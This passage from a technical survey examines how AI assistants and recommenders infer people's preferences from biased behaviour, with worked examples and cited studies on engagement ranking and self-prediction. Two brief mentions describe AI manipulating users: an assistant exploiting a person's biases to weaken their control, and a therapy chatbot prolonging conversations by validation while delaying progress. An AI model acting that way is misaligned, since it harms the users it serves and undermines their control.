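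| What the algorithm says | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| "Safe" if M is above 0.5, otherwise "risky" | 0.125 | 0.141 |
| "Safe" or "risky", with the best cutoff | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| "Safe", "risky" or "don't know", with the best cutoffs | 0.083 | 0.089 |

Moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.56, so that the algorithm outputs "safe" less often, undoes only about a tenth of the damage. Adding a "don't know" message helps much more, but mainly because three messages can carry more information than two, which would reduce the loss even if Δ were 0. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if the algorithm can send a neutral message that puts no pressure on the person, some policy always does at least as well as both the person alone and the algorithm alone.

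Withholding a risk score can help even when it only removes information. Suppose that the person reads the algorithm's score as an implicit recommendation, and that the probability of a bad outcome is (M + H)/2. With Δ = 2, a score just above the midpoint makes the person play safe whatever their own evidence suggests, while a score just below it lets them use that evidence fully. If the algorithm withholds the score whenever M is between about 0.29 and 0.71, the extra loss from the implicit recommendation and the missing information totals 0.007, compared with 0.021 if it always reports the score. Withholding the score in the same range would only harm a person with Δ = 0, so the designer needs some idea of how reluctant people are to reject advice.

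McLaughlin and Spiess don't estimate Δ, but they cite experiments in which people followed algorithmic advice more closely when they saw it before forming a provisional judgement. Participants in the basket game described earlier also took a suggestion more often when it came before their own choice. If the assistant asks for the person's own view first, it may therefore reduce the pressure without withholding anything.

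## What goes wrong when the model of human error is wrong

The calculations so far assumed that the assistant had an accurate model of the person's mistakes, with the right β and usually the right strength for any bias. A real assistant has to learn this model, most obviously from the person's behaviour. But it also has to learn what the person wants from that behaviour, so it must estimate both from the same observations.

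### Why behaviour can't separate preferences from errors

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that no observer can infer an irrational person's preferences from behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function R combined with a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). They suppose that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help.

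Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward function and always outputs that behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, its loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour is at least half the largest possible loss.

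In the Boltzmann formula, for example, values appear only in the product βv, so reversing the signs of both β and v leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose a viewer picks a documentary over a comedy 95.3% of the time. The viewer may value the documentary at 10 and the comedy at 4, with β = 0.5. Or they may value them at −10 and −4, with β = −0.5, and tend to pick what they like least. An assistant that can show only one film should show the documentary in the first case and the comedy in the second. The ambiguity about scale described earlier was milder because it preserved the order of the options.

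One might hope to dismiss the perverse viewer as a needlessly complicated explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both p and R. They point to three absurd explanations that are all very short:

- the person wants nothing and would behave this way regardless;
- the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
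- the person gets −1 for whatever they actually do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program that already describes the behaviour needs only a few more lines to construct any of these explanations. A sensible explanation can't be much shorter, because it must also contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. Reversing the sign of a sensible reward function and its planner also takes only a few lines, so the sensible version is hardly simpler than its opposite. This argument holds only for programming languages in which operations such as negation and finding a maximum are short, as they are in ordinary ones.

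Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd ones. This is plausible because a sensible account has to include how strong each bias is in each situation, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. Even without the conjecture, the rest of the argument is enough to show that we can't rely on simplicity to pick out the right preferences.

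People nevertheless judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, call these "normative assumptions", and suggest building some of them into AI systems.

Modest assumptions can supply much of what is missing. Requiring β to be positive excludes the perverse viewer. Suppose the designer also assumes that a film's position on the screen affects whether the viewer clicks on it but not how much they enjoy it. Take a viewer with β = 0.5 who values the comedy 2 points above the documentary and who, as in an earlier example, would play the top film 80% of the time without thinking. Their log-odds of choosing the documentary are −1 + 1.39 = 0.39 when it is on top and −1 − 1.39 = −2.39 when the comedy is. The average is −1, which is β times the gap in value,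 so the assistant can separate the preference from the habit by swapping the films. The designer can't use clicks to justify the assumption about position, because a viewer who enjoyed a film more when it was on top could produce the same data.

### Treating a biased person as merely noisy

Most work on inferring rewards assumes that people are noisily rational. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated what happens when people have other biases. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's reward function, so inferences about it can't be checked directly.

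They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation for a perfectly rational planner:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over next states s′.

Changing one part of this calculation at a time gave them eight biases:

| Part changed | Simulated bias |
|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Misjudging how predictable the world is; optimism or pessimism |
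| Size of rewards | Loss aversion, with less sensitivity to large amounts |
| Adding up rewards | Caring about the most intense moment instead of the total |
| Weight on the future | Heavier discounting; planning only a few steps ahead; hyperbolic discounting |

In one set of simulations, an observer watched a person act in 20 small, randomly generated worlds and tried to work out which of 64 reward functions the person had. The observer knew the person's exact bias. For every bias except loss aversion, there was some strength at which the observer, given enough data, learned more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one. After 30 actions, an optimistic person was the most informative.

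A driving simulation helps explain why. The driver had to merge into traffic and had one of four possible sets of preferences, which placed different weights on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their preferences, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to try to overtake. Watching this driver gave the observer half of the information it lacked. Biased behaviour reveals more than rational behaviour in situations where only the biased behaviour varies with preferences. The Boltzmann mistakes described earlier can reveal preferences for the same reason.

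The advantage depends on having the right model. When the observer assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 10, its inferences about people with other biases were much worse, and Chan and colleagues report that it could do better by ignoring the behaviour. In one example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

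The viewer who tends to play the top film shows how evidence can leave an assistant worse off. They still prefer the comedy by 2 points, but the documentary is now always on top, so they pick it 59.5% of the time. Suppose the assistant knows β and the size of the gap and starts with a 50% probability for each direction of preference. In ten typical evenings, the viewer picks the documentary six times and the comedy four times. The assistant's conclusion depends on how often it thinks the viewer would play the top film without thinking:

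| Assumed habit | Probability that the viewer prefers the comedy |
|---|---|
| None (Boltzmann choice) | 12% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80%, the true figure | 98% |

With the Boltzmann model, the probability the assistant assigns to the truth falls from 50% before any clicks to 12%. After a hundred evenings with the same proportions, it would fall to about two in a billion.

More encouragingly, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better in the simulations than one that assumed Boltzmann choice, as the middle row illustrates. Modelling one form of short-sightedness as another also helped. An assistant that accounts for the habit predicts that even a comedy lover will click on the top film fairly often, so it treats a click on the film below as much stronger evidence of what the user likes.

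Approximate knowledge of a person's errors can still mislead the assistant. If the assistant assumes the habit is 95%, it will misjudge a viewer who does prefer documentaries. Such a viewer picks the documentary on about nine evenings out of ten, and the assistant then puts the probability that they prefer it at only 30%. Chan and colleagues say that benefiting from a person's irrationality, rather than only avoiding the worst inferences, requires a precise model.

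### How small errors in the model affect the inferred reward

The comparison with Boltzmann choice involved large errors in the model of the person, since most of the simulated biases look nothing like random noise. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether small ones can be just as damaging. They measure error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones.

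In the worst case, a small error in the model of human behaviour can lead to a badly wrong reward function. Their Theorem 2 covers problems with a continuous range of actions, such as choosing a steering angle. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, however small a divergence from the model is allowed, some pattern of human behaviour stays within it in every situation and makes the observed actions the most likely ones. Yet an observer who relies on the assumed model infers reward parameters whose squared error is more than half the largest possible.

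The proof constructs this person by changing the assumed probabilities only at the actions in the data. Steering angle is continuous, so a very narrow spike in probability at one angle hardly affects the overall distribution. But the observer fits the reward function to the probabilities of the recorded angles, so the spikes can completely change the result. A real person would have to be biased at precisely the points that the observer happened to record, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely. Such narrow spikes also cannot occur when a person chooses from a menu of a few films.

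Theorem 3 gives a guarantee for better-behaved cases. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards, by at least some amount c, as the reward parameters vary. Roughly, this means that a person's response to a reward doesn't reverse. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

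expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The average covers the situations the person encounters. Improving the model then lowers the upper bound on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues note that some simple navigation problems violate the condition.

The guarantee can still be loose, because c is tiny when the person nearly always picks the same film. For a choice between two films, c is the smallest value of β²p(1 − p) over the gaps considered, where p is the probability of choosing the better film. Suppose β is 0.5 but the assistant thinks it is 0.4. Given the gap of 6 between the documentary and the comedy, the assistant predicts that the viewer will pick the documentary 91.7% of the time. The true figure is 95.3%, so the divergence is only 0.0098. But to explain the 95.3%, the assistant has to infer a gap of 7.5 instead of 6, a squared error of 2.25.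 The theorem's bound on this error is about 3.5 if gaps range from 0 to 7.5. A model can therefore predict choices well and still misjudge how much they matter to the person, which is the problem of scale again.

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. They simulated players who were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning. In each case, the inferred reward was more accurate when the divergence was smaller.

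They also collected games from ten people and trained a model to imitate them. The people didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gradually changed the observer's model from a near-perfect player into this imitation. The closer the model came to the imitation, the more accurately the observer inferred the landing pad's location.

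This is better evidence than the simulations of 2021 alone, but the test was easy. The observer had to infer only a single number, and its model moved in a straight line towards the correct one. Researchers who improve a model of film viewers may correct one bias and leave another that had been cancelling it out. Hong and colleagues also assume that the correct model would identify the reward function uniquely, which sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. They warn that someone who relies on the guarantee when its condition fails could get a catastrophically wrong answer without noticing.

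### Options the person never considered

An assistant can have the right β and still be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. An assistant that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet concludes that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

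The same thing can happen on a video service. Suppose a viewer spends the whole weekend wanting to learn something, and the assistant starts with a probability of 0.6 that they do. On Friday it lists a comedy first and a documentary further down the page. The viewer starts the comedy without scrolling, so they never see the documentary. Their choice is no evidence of which film they prefer, and the probability should stay at 0.6. But an assistant that treats the choice as a rejection of the documentary lowers it to 0.069.

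If the same thing happens on Saturday, the probability falls to 0.004. The assistant's confidence that the viewer wants to unwind is now above 95.3%, the threshold for removing an option in an earlier section. By the usual calculation it should drop the documentary from the menu, which leaves the viewer no chance to correct the mistake.

Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by how the assumed options relate to the real ones and by whether the person could have chosen the best option. They tested 24 simulated cases of each type, in which a robot watched someone cross a grid containing patches of lava and then planned its own route. Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real options, so a negative figure means that the error happened to help:

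| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some real ones missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and some extra | No | 0.228 |
| Some real ones missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 for every type, so the errors often didn't change the robot's route. The high average in the last row comes from a few extreme cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In such cases, the person picked the best of a poor set of options, but this was the worst of the options the robot assumed they had. The robot therefore inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

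The first two rows swap the real set and the assumed one. If the person would choose the same option from either set, this swap turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero when both versions are equally likely. The result depends on this symmetry, which real mistakes may not have. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the square labelled as the goal, although another route would have avoided the lava. The robot's model left out this restriction, and its regret was 0.666.

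Based on these results, Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should tend to assume a large set of options. This is fairly safe if people usually notice the best option, but it is awkward advice for a recommender, because the assistant in the film example went wrong by assuming that the viewer had seen the whole page. The example is also worse than the fourth row of the table suggests. A person who chooses the better of two visible options rejects the other, and the robot can learn from that. The viewer saw only one film, so their choice rejected nothing, and the assistant took it as evidence for the opposite of what they wanted.

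A better remedy is for the assistant to allow that the viewer may never have scrolled. If it gives this a probability of one half, the comedy click on Friday lowers the probability of a learning mood only to 0.45. The assistant could also record which films appeared on the viewer's screen, though a film can be visible without the viewer noticing it.

### Advice for people with unknown biases

The studies above measure how well an observer infers a reward function. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) simulates an assistant that acts on its inferences. The assistant can only suggest the person's next action. It has never seen the person solve the problem, so it has to learn both their goal and their biases while helping.

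In this model, the person first picks an action by a Boltzmann choice, which may start from an uneven default. They then make a second Boltzmann choice between this action and the suggested one, with a separate rationality parameter because comparing two actions is easier. Both choices depend on the long-term value the person expects from each action, and this expectation may be biased. After each response, the assistant updates its beliefs about the person's goal and bias together. It plans ahead by simulating possible sequences of suggestions and responses.

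One task was to plan a day trip by choosing from 100 attractions. About half of the simulated travellers had an anchoring bias that made them refuse to consider any attraction more than 500 metres from their current route. Such a traveller turns down a distant museum even if they would love it. An assistant that doesn't know about the bias may conclude that they dislike museums.

De Peuter and Kaski ran the task 75 times. From the 18th interaction on, travellers who received advice had better plans than travellers helped by any of the competing methods, most of which learned the goal first and then planned the trip themselves. After 11 interactions, the advice-giving assistant also did better when it inferred whether each traveller had the bias than when it assumed that everyone had it or that nobody did.

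In the other task, a simulated manager decided how much of three products to make and could be too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand. The average total rewards over 20 runs were:

| Who made the decisions | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Manager alone | 123.7 |
| Manager with advice | 185.5 |
| Software that first watched the manager for 10 steps | 165.6 |
| Software that knew the manager's true goal | 187.6 |

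The standard errors are between about 8 and 12. Advice brought the biased manager close to what software with perfect knowledge of the goal could achieve. But the manager had to make all 50 decisions. When the manager could make only a few, leaving everything to software was better, even if the software had only its initial beliefs about the goal.

These results are consistent with the argument that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from errors, because the assistant knew which kind of bias was possible and only had to work out whether a person had it, or how strongly. The simulated people also followed the formula the assistant used to predict them. De Peuter and Kaski didn't test what happens if this formula is wrong, and they say a perfect model of a person is unlikely.

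De Peuter and Kaski argue that advice should be fairly safe when the assistant is mistaken, because people can ignore bad suggestions. This argument works only if people usually do ignore them. It is weaker for a doctor who fears a malpractice claim, or for a person whose bias makes the bad suggestion attractive. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit those biases to weaken the person's control.

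Zhu and colleagues' 2026 planner also infers the strength of a known type of bias from simulated responses, so it does not address unknown biases.

### Eight models of a Minecraft player

In 2025, *AssistanceZero* compared human models in a much larger task and tested one of the resulting assistants on people. The task is a version of the building game Minecraft in which the player can see a plan of a house and the assistant can't. The assistant works out the plan from the player's actions and places or removes blocks itself. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

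The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with a human helper. They assigned the goal in every session, so they knew what it was. This avoids much of the difficulty of separating preferences from errors, as long as the players really were trying to build the house. A video service can't use this method because it can't assign preferences to its viewers.

They then built eight models of a human player:

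- two *reward-based* models, which learned to build houses efficiently without using any human data. One of them, trained with a method called PPO, approximated Boltzmann choice;
- three *imitation* models, which learned to predict what the recorded players did next. One used the sessions without a helper, one used the sessions with a helper, and one used both;
- three *combined* models, which started from the imitation models and searched ahead for actions that would earn more reward.

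The combined models resemble the limited-effort account of Boltzmann choice, with a default policy learned from real people. The table compares the reward-based models with the imitation and combined models that used all 18 sessions. Prediction error is the cross-entropy with the actions of people building alone, and lower is better:

| Model | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
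|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based, PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-based, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Combined | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-based models built far too quickly and predicted people badly. Assuming the scores use natural logarithms, guessing uniformly at random among the game's roughly 20,000 actions would give a prediction error of about 9.9, and the approximately Boltzmann model did worse than that. It assigned high probability to actions people didn't take.

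The imitation model had the lowest prediction error but finished much less of the house than people did. The paper suggests that its small errors accumulated, with each wrong block leading to a situation it was less prepared for. Searching ahead made the predictions slightly worse but brought the building speed close to people's. Predicting single actions accurately is therefore not enough if the assistant has to plan for what a person will do over a whole session.

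The researchers trained one assistant with each model and tested it with all eight simulated players. They judged the assistants by how much of the house was finished and how many blocks the player had to place or remove. The combined models produced the best assistants and the reward-based models the worst. This ranking may favour models based on human data, because six of the eight test players learned from the same five people. The comparison also included only one approximately Boltzmann model, and a noisier one might have done better.

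For further tests, the researchers chose the assistant trained with the combined model in the table. With that model as the player, the assistant built 26% of the house, and the player had to place or remove 179 blocks instead of 245. With an assistant trained to imitate the human helper, the player had to place or remove 241 blocks.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of these two assistants and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated the helpfulness of the assistant trained with the combined model at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the combined-model assistant than alone. Several liked how it learned from corrections, for example by removing other misplaced blocks after they had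 removed one or two.

The study shows that a model based on data from only five people can be good enough to train a useful assistant. It doesn't confirm the ranking of the eight models, since the other seven assistants never played with real people. A recommender would also need to predict whether people follow its suggestions. This assistant could avoid that because it placed the blocks itself.

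## Choices driven by impulse instead of considered preference

Suppose a video service offers two videos, X and Y, which a viewer would value at 0 and 1 on reflection. X has a gripping thumbnail that adds 2 to its appeal at the moment of choosing, while Y's thumbnail adds nothing. The total appeal is then 2 for X and 1 for Y. If the viewer makes a Boltzmann choice with β = 1 based on these totals, they pick X 73.1% of the time.

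Suppose the assistant assumes Boltzmann choice over considered value. It also assumes that one video is better by 1, and starts with even odds on which one it is. Each click multiplies the odds that the chosen video is better by about 2.7. After ten typical evenings, with seven clicks on X and three on Y, the assistant assigns a 98.2% probability to X being better. After a hundred typical evenings, it puts the chance that Y is better at about 1 in 10²⁰.

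By the usual calculation, the assistant removes Y once it is more than 73.1% sure that the viewer prefers X, which happens when X has two more clicks than Y. The viewer then gets 0 every evening. They would get 0.269 on average from a menu with both videos, and 1 from Y alone. Even an assistant that ignored the clicks and showed one of the videos at random would give them 0.5 on average.

If X had no thumbnail appeal, the same viewer would pick Y 73.1% of the time, and the same updating would lead the assistant to the truth. Impulse acts like the bias λ described earlier, and here it outweighs the gap in value, so more data doesn't help. A higher β makes things worse because β now measures how closely choices follow a video's pull instead of its value. At β = 3, the viewer picks X 95.3% of the time, and the menu with both videos is worth only 0.047.

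The habit of playing the top film was also a bias, but the assistant could correct for it by swapping the films' positions. That doesn't work here, because the video itself triggers the impulse wherever it is listed. Behaviour alone can't separate preferences from errors, so the assistant needs some other kind of evidence.

Most recommenders rely on engagement, meaning measured behaviour, such as clicks and viewing time, used as a proxy for what people value. After clicks turned out to reward misleading titles, companies including Yahoo and Facebook added dwell time, the time someone spends on a page before returning to the results. Dwell time helps identify empty articles with good headlines, but not videos that are hard to stop watching. Stray and colleagues warn that moving from clicks to time in the app could reduce clickbait but increase addiction. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI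 Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural data disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, especially where people make many choices in quick succession. If so, behavioural data may be most misleading on the services that collect the most of it.

### A model with two systems

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. The platform in their model aims to make its users happy, as an assistant in an assistance game does, but it observes only behaviour and assumes that behaviour reveals preferences.

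The user in this model has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current video. System 2 looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's actual ones. If a video appeals to system 1, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the service, knowing that system 1 may take over.

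Four numbers describe the situation:

- v, the average value of a video to system 2 while it is still interested;
- W, the value of whatever else the user could do in the time a video takes;
- q, the probability after each video that system 2 still wants more (the *span* of the content);
- p, the probability that a video appeals to system 1 (its *moreishness*).

System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the session continues for as long as the videos keep appealing to system 1. This adds p/(1 − p) videos on average, each of which loses W. Therefore

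expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and both are zero. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the formulas give:

| Moreishness p | Videos per session | Utility to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

As a platform tries increasingly moreish videos, sessions lengthen from two videos to six, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions is worth exactly 0 to the user.

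The platform can't use session lengths as an advance warning. Both phases of a session end at random in the same way, so swapping p and q doesn't change the distribution of session lengths. In the example, sessions average five videos whether q is 0.75 and p is 0.5 or the reverse, but they are worth 7 to the user in the first case and 1 in the second.

Moreishness can benefit the user, since videos that grip people are often also more enjoyable. Suppose v = 3 + 2p, with W and q as before. The user is best off at p = 0.5, where a session is worth 5, compared with 4 at p = 0. But the platform gets the longest sessions at p ≈ 0.88, where the user watches 9.5 videos on average and gains nothing.

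Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement and utility can favour different content for only two reasons. The most engaging content may be more moreish than the best content, or it may have a longer span and a lower value per video. The second reason doesn't involve impulse. For example, a single repair video worth 5 gives the user 4 after subtracting W, while a series of videos worth 1.5 each, with q = 0.8, gives 2.5 but keeps the user watching for five videos instead of one. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement is close to optimal.

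### What the two-system model implies for design

The platform can look for signs of moreishness in data other than session lengths. If it asks people after each session how satisfied they were, satisfaction should eventually fall with session length when p is greater than q, and rise when q is greater than p. A survey could tell apart the two kinds of content that looked identical in the viewing logs. The platform could also ask people how long they meant to stay, since on average they exceed that by p/(1 − p). Sessions getting longer while fewer people open the service is another warning sign.

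Changes to the interface also provide evidence. Autoplay makes it harder for system 2 to regain control, so if it increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. A reminder to take a break makes it easier for system 2 to regain control, so if people often leave as soon as they see one, they were probably watching on impulse.

Breaks can also help directly. In the model, a break is an item with no value and no moreishness that doesn't change the desire for more videos. Suppose one item in five is a break that takes as long as a video. For the content in the table with p = 0.75, this raises the user's utility from 1 to 2. For content with p = 0, it lowers utility from 4 to 3.5, so the platform needs to know roughly which kind of content it has.

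The model also gives a reason to keep menus short. In one version, the user picks the next video by looking through a set of previews in random order and taking the first that appeals to system 1. System 2 chooses only if none does. If each preview has a 10% chance of appealing to system 1, system 1 makes 27% of choices from three previews and 65% of choices from ten. Maximising engagement therefore tends to produce menus that are too long. Kleinberg and colleagues also construct an exception, in which a longer menu makes people more selective about staying, so they watch less and gain more.

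These results are theoretical, and the model assumes that people can accurately predict how much a visit will be worth to them and that the content doesn't change their tastes. Someone who underestimates p will keep coming back to a service that makes them worse off, so the platform won't see them quit.

### Users who steer the platform

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how much foresight people need to steer a platform that learns from their behaviour. The platform in this model optimizes only for engagement, so it doesn't share the user's goal as an assistant would. The user's deliberate system 2 determines whether they start an item, and their impulsive system 1 determines how long they then stay.

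The model is a Stackelberg game, in which leaders commit to a strategy and a follower plays a best response. The users are the leaders, and they commit to how often they will start each kind of item. The platform is the follower. It has enough data to know how each type of user behaves, and it uses this to choose what to recommend. During a session, it also updates its estimate of which type of user it is serving.

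The main case has two kinds of item. Everyone spends longer on the tempting kind, but some users benefit more from the other. In one of Shirali's examples, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose this listener spends ten minutes on the singer's songs and five on calm music. The platform will favor the singer's songs unless the listener accepts them less than half the time.

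If enough users are like this listener, the platform starts with calm music and the listener never has to refuse anything. If they are rare, it starts with the singer, and the listener has to turn the songs down to be recognised. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to them and the singer 8, and that they discount rewards by a factor γ with each recommendation. Always accepting the singer is worth 8/(1 − γ). Refusing once and getting calm music from then on is worth 10γ/(1 − γ), which is more if γ is above 0.8. In terms of the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), the listener has to look more than five recommendations ahead. In general, the horizon must exceed

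r_b / (r_b − r_a),

where r_b is the reward from the item the user prefers and r_a the reward from the tempting one. Shirali calls this minimum horizon the burden of alignment. If the singer were worth 9, the horizon would have to exceed 10, and if the singer were worth 2, it would only have to exceed 1.25. Steering therefore takes the most foresight when the temptation is nearly as good as the alternative, though each recommendation the user fails to change then also loses them less.

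A user with a shorter horizon accepts every tempting item, and their losses grow for as long as they use the service. A user with a longer horizon loses only a fixed amount while the platform learns their type.

A button that signals disinterest makes steering easier, even when the effort of each press lowers the listener's payoff by 1. In equilibrium, a listener with enough foresight presses it when the singer comes on but still listens to just under half of those songs. The press reveals their type, so they no longer have to give up all of the singer's songs to be recognised. The required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5, and it would fall to about 3 if pressing the button took almost no effort.

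The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that charges for each call. Shirali contrasts a student who benefits from a long conversation with an engineer who wants a quick answer, and describes a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings while delaying their progress.

Shirali acknowledges that real users may not know their own rewards and that real platforms don't fully know users' strategies. The assumption that system 2 controls every decision to start an item may matter more. The viewer who clicks on X because of its thumbnail can't commit to refusing it. A button helps that viewer only if they think to press it afterwards. An assistant that shared the viewer's goal should treat that press as evidence about value that the click didn't provide.

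### An audit of engagement ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm selected with what people said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

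The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers typically varied:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
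| Wanting to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking. Yet the participants liked its selection only slightly better overall, and liked its political tweets less. We would expect this if impulse drives some of the engagement, but it isn't proof, because Milli and colleagues didn't measure impulse, and people may have reasons to read tweets that they would rather not see more of. The slight overall preference for the engagement-based selection also means that the ranking wasn't simply contrary to what users said they wanted.

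In an exploratory analysis, the researchers took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and simulated a feed of the ten that person most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-based feed and made people happier. But the fall in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-based feed, and there were fewer tweets from political opponents. People may therefore prefer to hear from their own side even on reflection, in which case asking them what they want won't remove that preference.

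The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated every tweet instead of scrolling past some. The simulated feed also had only about twenty tweets to draw on, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A platform with millions to choose from might find civil tweets that people would welcome from their political opponents.

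### How well people predict their own ratings

Asking people what they want helps only if they know something the recommender doesn't. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this in *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), using data from MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender at the University of Minnesota. Between March 2023 and May 2024, its homepage asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. Members made 26,020 guesses. In 551 cases, from 277 members, they rated the film at least a day later, and nothing in the data showed that they had seen it before guessing.

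Chen and colleagues compared these guesses with MovieLens's own predictions and with three models they trained themselves. Matrix factorisation represents the tastes of members and the features of films as lists of numbers. The neighbourhood model relies on the member's ratings of similar films. The combined model uses all the machine predictions together with facts about the member and the film. The last column shows how often each method correctly ordered two films that the same member later rated differently:

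| Prediction | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Neighbourhood model | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

Adding the guess to the combined model's inputs reduced its mean squared error by 26%. The guess was clearly better at predicting the rating. Ranking a member's films is closer to what a recommender does, and on that task the guess clearly beat only MovieLens. Its lead over the trained models could be due to chance.

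Members might have rated films to match what they had guessed. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked at 238 films that members had rated at least a month before guessing and then said they hadn't seen. The guesses still had a correlation of 0.67 with the old ratings, which they couldn't have influenced. But the models did at least as well on these mostly older and popular films, with correlations of around 0.7.

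The main sample covers only 2.1% of the guesses, because people mostly watch what they expect to like. Members later rated 10.2% of the films they had expected to give five stars and 0.6% of those they had expected to give one star. The guesses still did better when the researchers reweighted the sample to correct for this, but reweighting can account only for differences recorded in the data.

All the models in the study learned from ratings, which people give after some thought, not from clicks, so the study doesn't compare impulse with considered preference. It shows that people have information about their own considered judgement that even a good model of their past ratings lacks. A recommender trained on clicks would presumably gain more from asking users, but the study didn't test that.

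### Asking people what they endorse

People rarely answer when asked. MovieLens showed its question 3.0 million times and got no answer 98.8% of the time. Only 3,200 of the 22,382 members who saw the question made any guesses, and those members may differ from the rest.

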